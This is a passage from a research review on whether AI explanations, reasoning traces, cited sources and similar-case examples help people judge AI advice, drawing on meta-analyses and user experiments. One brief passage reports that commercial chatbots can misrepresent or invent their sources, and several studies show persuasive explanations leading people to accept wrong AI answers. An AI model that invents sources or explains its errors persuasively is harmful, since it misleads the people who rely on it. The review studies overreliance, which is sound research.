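The evidence on reasoning traces comes from small studies in which researchers asked people to work with the traces. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the traces were too long and repetitive, and that they could not follow the logic when the model corrected itself or jumped ahead. One participant checked whether the initial plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself.

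*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested Hippo, an interface that arranges a model's reasoning as a tree users can edit. One participant who had only skimmed the reasoning in an ordinary interface spent more time on it in Hippo. Another read a lot of it but thought doing so every time might not be practical. Engaging with the reasoning made seven participants more cautious about the final answer and seven less cautious, while two reported no change.

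A trace or a source can also influence people who never read it. Spillner and colleagues say that, in their own experience with language models, people often take into account that a source is there but not what it contains. A few of Anik and Bunt's participants responded the same way to descriptions of training data.

### Reasons for not reading

The evidence is strongest for the two reasons that Chan tested, unwelcome content and misjudged value, because random assignment isolated them. People with the repayment bonus avoided explanations that might expose discrimination but not ones about phone numbers. In the second experiment, the private note raised what people would pay if they had received a short lesson and lowered it if they had not. These results establish that both reasons exist, but not how much either contributes when a birdwatcher ignores a heatmap that is unlikely to make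 her feel guilty.

Agreement with the AI is a plausible reason, but Spillner and colleagues did not assign it at random. People tend to agree with the AI on easy cases, which they would probably have decided quickly anyway. The analysis adjusted for differences between cases and for how long each person took to make the first choice. This removes only part of the problem, because two people who spend the same time on the same case may still differ in how sure they are.

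Interviewees most readily gave time as their reason for not reading explanations, but these studies test that reason least. None made the same explanation quicker to reach for some people than for others and then counted who read it. The dropout study came closest by presenting the same information in three formats, but it displayed the explanation whether or not people wanted it. Its participants were also paid online workers, who could gain by finishing sooner. Search logs cannot distinguish between the four reasons, since a person who leaves a source unopened may be satisfied, in a hurry or unaware that it is there.

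What a designer should do depends on why people skip explanations. Shorter explanations would help people who lack time, and a prompt might help those who misjudge an explanation's value, as the walk-through did in Chan's experiment. Neither would do much for a loan officer who would rather not know what the explanation says. Her employer could show it to her automatically or change how it pays her.

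It is often sensible to skip an explanation when the AI agrees with you. In the dropout study, participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the answers they agreed on would have been right about 84% of the time. In the other 16%, they would both have been wrong, as when the birdwatcher and the app both mistake a Marsh Wren for a House Wren. The explanation might be her only warning of the mistake, but she has little reason to open it when the app agrees with her.

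## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Seven of the 20 Merlin users interviewed wanted explanations to help them decide when to trust the app. To test whether explanations help with this, experiments can compare how many decisions people get right with and without them.

An explanation can raise that count in two ways. It can help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which is what the interviewees asked for. It can also persuade people to agree with the AI more often, which raises the count whenever the AI is better at the task than they are. A birdwatcher who copied an app more accurate than themselves would get more answers right without learning when to doubt it.

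### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. One experiment may score loan decisions and another X-rays, so researchers first convert each result to a common scale. The usual measure, Hedges' g, is roughly:

g = (average score in one group − average score in the other) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. In a loan experiment described below, participants decided correctly about 65% of the time, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. On that test, a g of 0.5 would mean five or six more correct decisions in every 100, and a g of 0.1 about one more.

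Each pooled estimate has a 95% confidence interval, a range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the experiments are compatible with no average effect. The interval is little help in predicting the result of any one experiment, because results vary widely between tasks.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People did much better with AI than alone, but on average the pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

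That last result is weak evidence about explanations because it compares experiments that included them with experiments that did not, and the two sets may have differed in other ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made a more direct comparison, using experiments in which some participants received AI advice with an explanation and others received AI advice alone. This part of the analysis covered 7,706 people, who all chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan.

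| Comparison | Source | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI advice with explanation against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanation against AI advice only | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

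The last two rows show that nearly all of the benefit came from the advice. On the loan test, the explanation would have added about one correct decision per 100.

Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation, participants dropped after the fact and selective reporting of results. Explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in the studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, but leaving them out reduced the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The form of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, counterfactuals −0.02 and example-based explanations, the subject of the next section, 0.07.

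A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find, read and code experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (effect size 0.53), and people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). This time, people gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation.

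The team calls this result exploratory. It again comes from comparing different experiments, and the team tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. The team also measured the gain against people working alone, so persuasion could have produced it. The AI helped most when it was better at the task than the person, and in those cases anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

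### Learning whether the AI was right

Most of these experiments never told participants whether their decisions were correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave this feedback. A typical study was one session of 30 cases with no practice.

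Feedback could make an explanation much more useful. Suppose the birdwatcher sees a heatmap with each identification and then learns the right answer. After 30 birds, she might notice that the app is usually wrong when the heatmap highlights the background. Without feedback, she would have to guess what a highlighted background implies.

The reanalysis fits this idea. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the estimate was positive (0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). These are Bayesian intervals, so the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside them if the model's assumptions hold. The second interval includes zero, so explanations with feedback may not have produced complementary performance. The evidence that feedback made a difference is stronger,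 with an estimated gap of 0.60 between the two conditions (from 0 to 0.94). In experiments without explanations, feedback did not clearly matter.

The positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations alone. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and researchers may have offered it mainly in tasks that were easier to learn. The direction of the pattern held when Berger and colleagues checked it against 12 other study features, one at a time, but they ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. Their May 2026 preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, concluded that explanations help "only" when people can learn from feedback, and the journal version changed this to "mainly".

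Many end users would get this feedback late or not at all. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. To check an identification, the birdwatcher would need an expert, or a good field guide and a clear view of the bird.

### Persuasion and the cost of checking

People may take an explanation as a sign that an AI system is competent, without examining the reasons given. If they do, and the system explains its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, they will accept more of both.

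*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. Confirming this from scratch means trying one divisor after another. If the AI adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can check the claim in under a minute, and a false explanation would fail the check. But if an AI predicts that a student will drop out and lists unpaid tuition as the main factor, the list doesn't show that the prediction is right, so the user still has to weigh the case as she would have without the explanation. Fok and Weld think most tasks are like the dropout prediction, whatever form the explanation takes.

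Whether explanations help also depends on how much effort people are willing to put into checking the AI's answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. In its experiments, when the task was harder, people made more use of explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. A bonus for correct work also reduced overreliance.

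Suppose the AI is wrong one time in ten, each mistake costs the user a dollar, and checking the explanation would always reveal the mistake. Each check then saves her ten cents on average. If checking takes more effort than ten cents is worth to her, she can reasonably accept the answer without reading the explanation. If doing the task herself takes less effort than checking, she has no use for the explanation. Explanations should therefore help most with tasks that take a lot of work to do but little to check.

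#### Loans and circuit boards

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested explanations on loan decisions, which are hard to check. The study asked 306 people to judge ten loan applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including feature attribution and counterfactuals. Three more groups got the same explanations through chatbots, one of which used a language model.

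People who saw explanations ended up agreeing with the AI 85% to 89% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw only its advice. Their accuracy was 63% to 67%, not significantly different from the 62% for advice alone. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their own answer 57% of the time on average. Those who used the dashboard or one of the two simpler chatbots did so 23% to 29% of the time, and those who used the language model did so 11% of the time.

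Explanations also made the task take longer. Sessions averaged 22 minutes without them and between 34 and 62 minutes with them. The group that talked to the language model took the longest and was worse than the other explanation groups at naming the features that mattered most to the AI. The researchers added this group after registering their plan, so its results need to be replicated. All four groups with explanations spent longer on the task, yet they gave up correct answers far more often than the group without explanations.

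An AI's judgment is easier to check when the task is inspecting electronic products. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory to look for defects in 200 product images. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI and a picture of a faultless product. Some also saw a heatmap showing where the AI had located a possible defect, so they could compare that spot with the same spot in the faultless picture.

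With the heatmap, the workers' average accuracy rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, on a measure that gives equal weight to faulty and faultless products. This was slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions (98.6% versus 93.5% without) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9% versus 86.4%), which is the trust calibration that Merlin's users hoped for. They took no longer to decide.

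The same team then gave 113 radiologists 50 chest X-rays to inspect for lung lesions. Heatmaps raised their accuracy too, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but in a different way. The radiologists followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% instead of 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but she has no image of the same patient's healthy lung for comparison and must still judge whether the shadow is a lesion. The gain in accuracy could matter to patients, but it came from agreeing more with a fairly good AI. Agreeing more would have done harm if the AI had been worse.

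### Written explanations and sources in chatbots

A chatbot's answers may be easier to check than a loan prediction. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that people using older decision aids often had no way to verify the advice before acting on it, whereas chatbot users can quickly look a fact up, ask again or ask for reasons. However, chatbot users may not make these checks.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how written explanations, sources or both affect people's reliance on a model's answers. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants said they judged answers by the explanations, the sources and whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

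The main experiment had 308 participants. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared reply from an invented chatbot named Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, but nobody told the participants this or whether their own answers were correct. The explanations were single paragraphs of facts supporting the chatbot's answer, and were not presented as descriptions of how the model had reached it. The sources were three links.

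| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

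Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement rose 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but participants who had sources were still right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

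Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, participants rated their confidence in their own final answer at 4.92 out of 7. When it included both, the rating rose to 5.61, although only 23.1% of those final answers were correct. Sources therefore had a mixed effect on calibration, because they led people to reject more wrong answers but also made them more confident in whatever they chose.

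#### When the AI is usually right

People would soon stop using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, so these overall scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. The acceptance rates in the table can be used to estimate the scores with a more accurate chatbot. If Theta were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, participants would be correct 65% of the time with the answer alone, 71% with sources, 75% with an explanation and 77% with both. Explanations would help participants more than sources if Theta were right more than about three-quarters of the time.

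People would probably behave differently with a better chatbot or easier questions, so the exact figures mean little. But the reversal shows why experiments can disagree about whether explanations help. If the AI is usually right, persuading people to agree with it raises their average score. They still accept its few wrong answers, though, and someone asking about a drug dose may care more about those than about the average.

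#### Why sources helped

The sources probably helped because some participants clicked on them. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question. Since participants chose whether to click, more careful participants may have been more likely to click, which could explain part of the gap.

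Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, which fits the low click rates in search summaries. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tested several commercial chatbots and found that, with each one, people clicked on or hovered over references less than a quarter of the time, yet mostly reported high satisfaction.

The experiment also used unusually good sources. The researchers found that all the links were real and relevant and mostly led to accurate information. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that commercial chatbots can misrepresent or invent their sources. Some of Theta's users treated the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility, which would make overreliance worse if the links were invented.

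Making an AI system's claims easier to check seems to help people judge them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* tested citations that opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. The citations made correct claims seem more accurate, and they tended to make incorrect ones seem less accurate than either the underlying code or no explanation did. The code contained the evidence too, but few people can find a mistake in code as quickly as in a table of results. Participants rated the claims' accuracy, but the experiments did not test how they would have acted on them.

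#### Contradictions

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For instance, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

Here the explanation worked as Fok and Weld say it should, because anyone who compared the two numbers could see that the answer was wrong. Nearly seven in ten people still accepted the answer. The contradictions also arose by chance in three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. A designer could highlight contradictions for users, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but that would not catch explanations that are consistent and false, the kind people accepted most.

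### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Kim and colleagues wrote their explanations to a standard length and format, but chatbots now offer several kinds of explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared four of them in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. An AI had answered four of the eight correctly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

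Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the model's answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A second model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they were not a record of how the first model had reached its answer.

The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. It also concludes that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

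The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It doesn't directly measure the share of wrong answers that people accepted, but that can be calculated from the paper's tables. People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of answers, and 47.3% of those were wrong, so 27.1% of all answers were both accepted and wrong. Since half of all answers were wrong, this group accepted 27.1 ÷ 50, or about 54%, of the wrong ones. The same calculation for the other groups matches a later table in the paper, which also gives the share of right answers accepted.

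| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

These figures only partly support the conclusion. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. They were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as the group that saw arguments on both sides. People who saw summaries also did slightly better than the answer-only group on both right and wrong answers, although Palod and colleagues attribute this benefit only to the two-sided arguments. The group with no explanation did worst on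 the paper's own measure of false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute that to participants' limited knowledge, but they had set out to study people with limited knowledge.

The case against one-sided arguments is a little stronger. People accepted wrong answers most often when they saw one-sided arguments, though the rate was only about four points higher than when they saw the answer alone. Two-sided arguments led to the lowest rate, about seven points below the rate for the answer alone.

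Groups of 25 are too small to establish differences of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% interval for the seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments would run from 21 points fewer wrong answers accepted to seven points more. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person judged four wrong answers and some people are more trusting than others. Detecting a real seven-point difference in four out of five experiments would take about 180 people per group. Under the same assumption of independence, the 95% intervals for the increases in right answers accepted with traces and one-sided arguments just exclude zero, and both increases favour explanations.

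The two-sided arguments are still promising because they could give people something specific to check. But in the paper's example, where the AI had solved an integral correctly, the argument against the answer mostly listed mistakes people might make on such a problem, such as getting a sign wrong. A general warning like this might make people more careful, or it might make them doubt correct answers too.

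#### Which explanations people found helpful

Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Another model wrote the arguments, which had no connection with how the AI produced its answer, whereas the traces were at least text the AI generated while working toward its answer. Participants again favored a plausible explanation over one that was more likely to be faithful.

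When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. A confused or rambling trace may therefore have been a useful warning. If so, a product that rewrites its traces as clear summaries could remove that warning. The group that saw summaries did somewhat worse than the group that saw full traces, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

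People may also judge a trace by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning, some with errors that the researchers had inserted. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more tended to notice fewer errors. The study can't show whether agreement made people miss errors, since missing an error may have led them to agree.

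*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few studies have directly compared the kinds of supporting information that chatbots offer. Product teams therefore cannot yet look up whether a trace, a summary or a list of links works best. On present evidence, links that open directly on the relevant passage are the safest choice for factual questions, provided the links are accurate.

### What the experiments did not measure

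Most of Merlin's users hoped that explanations would teach them to identify birds. To test whether they do, researchers would have to give people explanations for a while, then take the AI away and compare how well they identify birds alone. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after each task to help people with the next one, and lists long-term learning among the outcomes that accuracy does not capture. The learning that Berger and colleagues discuss is mainly about when to rely on the AI, which a person could learn without becoming able to identify birds.

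None of the individual experiments tested whether explanations help people give the AI better inputs. The loan participants could edit an applicant's details and see how the prediction changed, but only to explore the model. The factory workers could not retake a blurred picture. Theta's users could write a follow-up question, and they wanted to for 71% of correct answers without explanations but only 28% of those with them. Explanations also made users less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when the answer was wrong (28%, compared with 65% without explanations). Nobody received a reply, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation would have led them to a better question.

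The experiments also scored people's decisions but not what they had to do with those decisions afterwards. The clinicians in Toronto wanted reasons partly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. An explanation may help a doctor discuss a diagnosis with the patient even if it doesn't change the diagnosis, but one that misdescribes the model could leave both of them misinformed.

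## Experiments that show people training examples

In Haag's pooled results, example-based explanations had about the same small effect as feature attribution. That average combines experiments that showed people only similar cases with experiments that also showed the AI's answers or the correct answers for those cases.

### What a similar case can tell a user

When an AI system shows a feature score, the user must decide whether the highlighted feature is a good reason for the answer, which takes some knowledge of the subject. If it shows a similar case instead, she can compare that case with the one at hand, and she may also learn how it turned out. If the outcomes of similar cases differ from the AI's answer, she has a reason to doubt it.

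Suppose the birdwatcher uploads a photo of a Marsh Wren and the app answers House Wren. The three most similar training photos are these:

| Similar training photo | Species in the photo | App's answer for that photo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | House Wren | House Wren |
| 2 | Marsh Wren | House Wren |
| 3 | Marsh Wren | House Wren |

If the app shows her everything in the table, she can see that two of the three birds most like hers were Marsh Wrens and that the app got both wrong. She can notice this without knowing anything about wrens.

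Other displays would hide the warning. If she saw only the photos, she would have to spot the white eyebrow herself. If she saw the photos and the app's answers but not the true species, she would read "House Wren" three times and feel reassured. An app that searched only its photos of House Wrens, as in the Merlin mock-ups, would never show her photos 2 and 3.

### Neighbours with the right answers attached

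Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, split 26 participants evenly between two tasks. Half used details such as age, occupation and education to judge whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read short online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases with an AI's prediction and thought aloud as they decided. Eight cases came with feature scores, and eight came with the two most similar cases in the training data (the nearest neighbours). Each neighbour was shown with the AI's prediction for it and the right answer. The researchers had deliberately included extra mistakes, so the AI was right in only ten of the 16 cases.

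When shown examples, participants were right 71.1% of the time on incomes and 71.2% on biographies. They had scored about 60% alone and the AI scored 62.5%, so on both tasks they achieved complementary performance, meaning that they did better with the AI's help than either did alone. Copying the neighbours' right answers would have scored 63% on incomes and 60% on biographies. When shown feature scores, participants were right 60.6% of the time on incomes and 64.4% on biographies. The biography score exceeds the AI's by much less than the margin of error.

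The paper's counts show where the difference came from. Pooled across the two tasks, they give these rates of correct decisions:

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| AI with feature scores | 87.7% | 20.5% | 62.5% |
| AI with examples | 87.7% | 43.6% | 71.2% |

When the AI was right, participants did equally well with feature scores and with examples. When it was wrong, feature scores led them to abandon many answers they had got right on their own. Their overall accuracy with feature scores was exactly what it would have been if they had copied the AI. With examples, they benefited from the AI's right answers and lost little accuracy because of its wrong ones.

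Most of this resistance came from cases where the AI had been wrong about both neighbours:

| AI's record on the two neighbours | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | Correct decisions when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 | no such cases |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |

Two wrong neighbours were a reliable warning, since they appeared only when the AI was wrong again. One wrong neighbour gave participants almost no information, because the AI was wrong in 37% of those cases, about the same as its error rate in the whole study. If the AI were right 80% of the time and the pattern held, a user would see two wrong neighbours in about six of every 100 cases. The AI would make another 14 mistakes without a clear warning, and participants corrected only a quarter of such mistakes.

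Some participants also learned from the neighbours. One read a biography that the AI had labelled as a teacher's, noticed that it mentioned the same kind of "sophisticated" art venues as two professors' biographies, and correctly chose professor. By contrast, one participant complained that the coloured word highlighting, which showed feature scores in this task, made them "think less".

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and ask readers to focus on trends. The gain from examples over working alone was statistically significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show how much the examples helped beyond the prediction itself. The participants were also unusual end users. The researchers recruited them on Twitter and inside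 a technology company, and 73% either used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts.

Eleven participants preferred feature scores, often because the scores were quicker to take in, but seven of the eleven had done better with examples.

The most useful part of this display was the AI's record on similar cases, and those cases don't have to come from the training data. A model that fits its training data almost perfectly would get hardly any similar training cases wrong, so the warning would almost never appear. Developers could instead show similar labelled cases kept out of training.

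### Whether people can judge the comparison

Comparing cases by eye works only if the user can see the differences that matter. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants saw a photo, an AI's label for it and the AI's confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Some judged photos from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 categories from animals to cooking pots, while others judged photos of 120 dog breeds.

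One group saw nothing more. Other groups also saw either a heatmap from an attribution method (GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation) or the three nearest training photos from the category the AI had named. Another group saw a heatmap that marked the most prominent object and was unrelated to the AI.

| Added information | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
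| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the AI | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest photos did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or the unrelated heatmap. In one case, the AI had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the photos showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Before each question, every group also saw a definition of the category and three random training photos from it, so the gain came from choosing photos similar to the one in question. Some of Merlin's users had doubted that such photos would add anything to the app's existing sample photos.

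With dog breeds, participants who saw the nearest photos or the Extremal Perturbation heatmap did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw GradCAM did not do significantly worse. The AI often confused the true breed with one that looked nearly identical, and people who didn't know dogs took the resemblance as confirmation that the AI was right. One participant in the Merlin interviews had predicted this problem for beginners comparing birds.

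But persuasion hurt accuracy on this mix of photos, because the AI was wrong about two-thirds of them, including a third that the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photos in their natural proportions. In that estimate, people with the nearest dog photos were right 82.9% of the time. A simple rule that accepted the AI's label whenever its confidence was high enough was right 81.1% of the time, and people with heatmaps or no explanation did worse than the rule. As in the estimates for Theta, persuasion may help when the AI is usually right.

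The biography and income study suggests that examples may help people with little knowledge, because they need none to notice that the AI was wrong about both neighbours. Its five weakest participants were right 43.8% of the time alone and 52.5% with examples. However, people chosen for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway, and these five would have done better still by copying the AI.

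### Examples without the right answers

Two larger experiments found no benefit from examples, but neither gave participants the information that had helped most in the smaller study. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), 274 people identified birds in 12 photos, using a reference picture of each species. They answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of the 12 photos, and could change their answer. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with feature highlighting, two similar training photos, both, or no explanation.

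| Help | Final answers correct | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Feature highlighting | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Highlighted examples | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

No form of explanation improved on the AI's suggestion alone. The two groups that saw examples kept fewer of their own correct answers than the group without explanations (95% interval: 1.0 to 24.6 points fewer). They also switched to the AI's correct answers more often than the feature group, which suggests that examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was correct.

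Casolin and colleagues left labels off the training photos so that examples wouldn't contain more information than feature highlighting. In ten of the 12 cases, both photos came from the species the AI had suggested. A participant looking at a wrong suggestion would therefore usually have seen two birds of the wrong species that resembled the bird they were trying to identify. This makes the comparison of formats fairer, but it removes most of the help that examples can give participants in noticing a wrong suggestion.

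In a second task, participants saw an explanation without the AI's suggestion and guessed what the suggestion was. When the AI was wrong and both example photos showed the species it suggested, participants who saw examples guessed its suggestion more often than those who saw feature highlighting, by 33.6 points. But a person who sees two House Wrens can guess that the app will suggest House Wren without knowing why, or whether it is right.

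The highlighted examples are a partial test of the combined explanation that Kim and colleagues proposed for Merlin. The highlighting did not help here, but it coloured individual pixels rather than marking a few parts and describing them.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four kinds of AI explanation for loan decisions in a study of 288 people. Four groups each saw one kind, either examples, feature scores, if-then rules or counterfactuals. A fifth group used the AI without explanations, and a sixth had no AI. Participants practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, and then judged eight more without feedback.

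No group's accuracy differed significantly from the others'. Counterfactuals came closest to significance (p = 0.015), but the researchers had set a threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Examples had no measurable effect, although they were laid out almost the same way as the counterfactuals. Participants who saw explanations still ranked them as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

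The examples were the three most similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each. The paper does not mention showing participants whether those predictions were right. An AI tends to treat similar applications alike, so three matching predictions show that it is consistent but not that it is correct.

The neighbours may not have been very similar either. The dataset had only 614 applications, about 490 of which served as training data, and each had 11 features. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) warn in their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that the nearest case can still be far away when training data is sparse. The participants also had little experience of judging loans. Those with AI help were right in about 52% of decisions, but would have been right in 62.5% if they had always copied the AI.

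#### Which difference mattered

The presence of right answers fits the pattern best, but no experiment isolated its effect. The study in which examples worked also had more technically experienced participants, who explained their reasoning to a researcher in sessions of about 45 minutes. Most participants in the larger studies worked online, in sessions of about 15 to 20 minutes. People who have to talk through every decision probably read explanations that others would skip.

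The choice of examples is another possible reason. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin that found no advantage for examples over feature scores. That experiment used only training cases that the AI had predicted correctly, so participants never saw the AI fail on a similar case. To test these possible reasons separately, researchers could give two comparable groups the same neighbouring examples and show the right answers to only one group.

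### How much the examples could have told people

When examples fail to help, they may have contained little useful information, or people may not have used what was there. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, developed a way to distinguish these possibilities. They imagine an ideal user who knows how every pattern in the data relates to the right answer and always makes the best decision. The value of an explanation by itself is then:

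value = ideal user's accuracy with only the explanation − ideal user's accuracy with no information about the case

They applied this to an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The ideal user could gain about 50 percentage points of accuracy from the text of the review. People's unaided judgments contained information worth about 10 points, or a fifth of that gain. Examples and heatmaps each contained information worth 20 to 25 points, or 40% to 50% of it.

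Some of this information overlapped with what people already knew. Their unaided judgments left about 40 points to gain, and the explanations alone could have supplied 26% to 39% of those, or roughly 10 to 16 points. The actual gains were somewhat smaller:

| Explanation | Gain in people's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Examples | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

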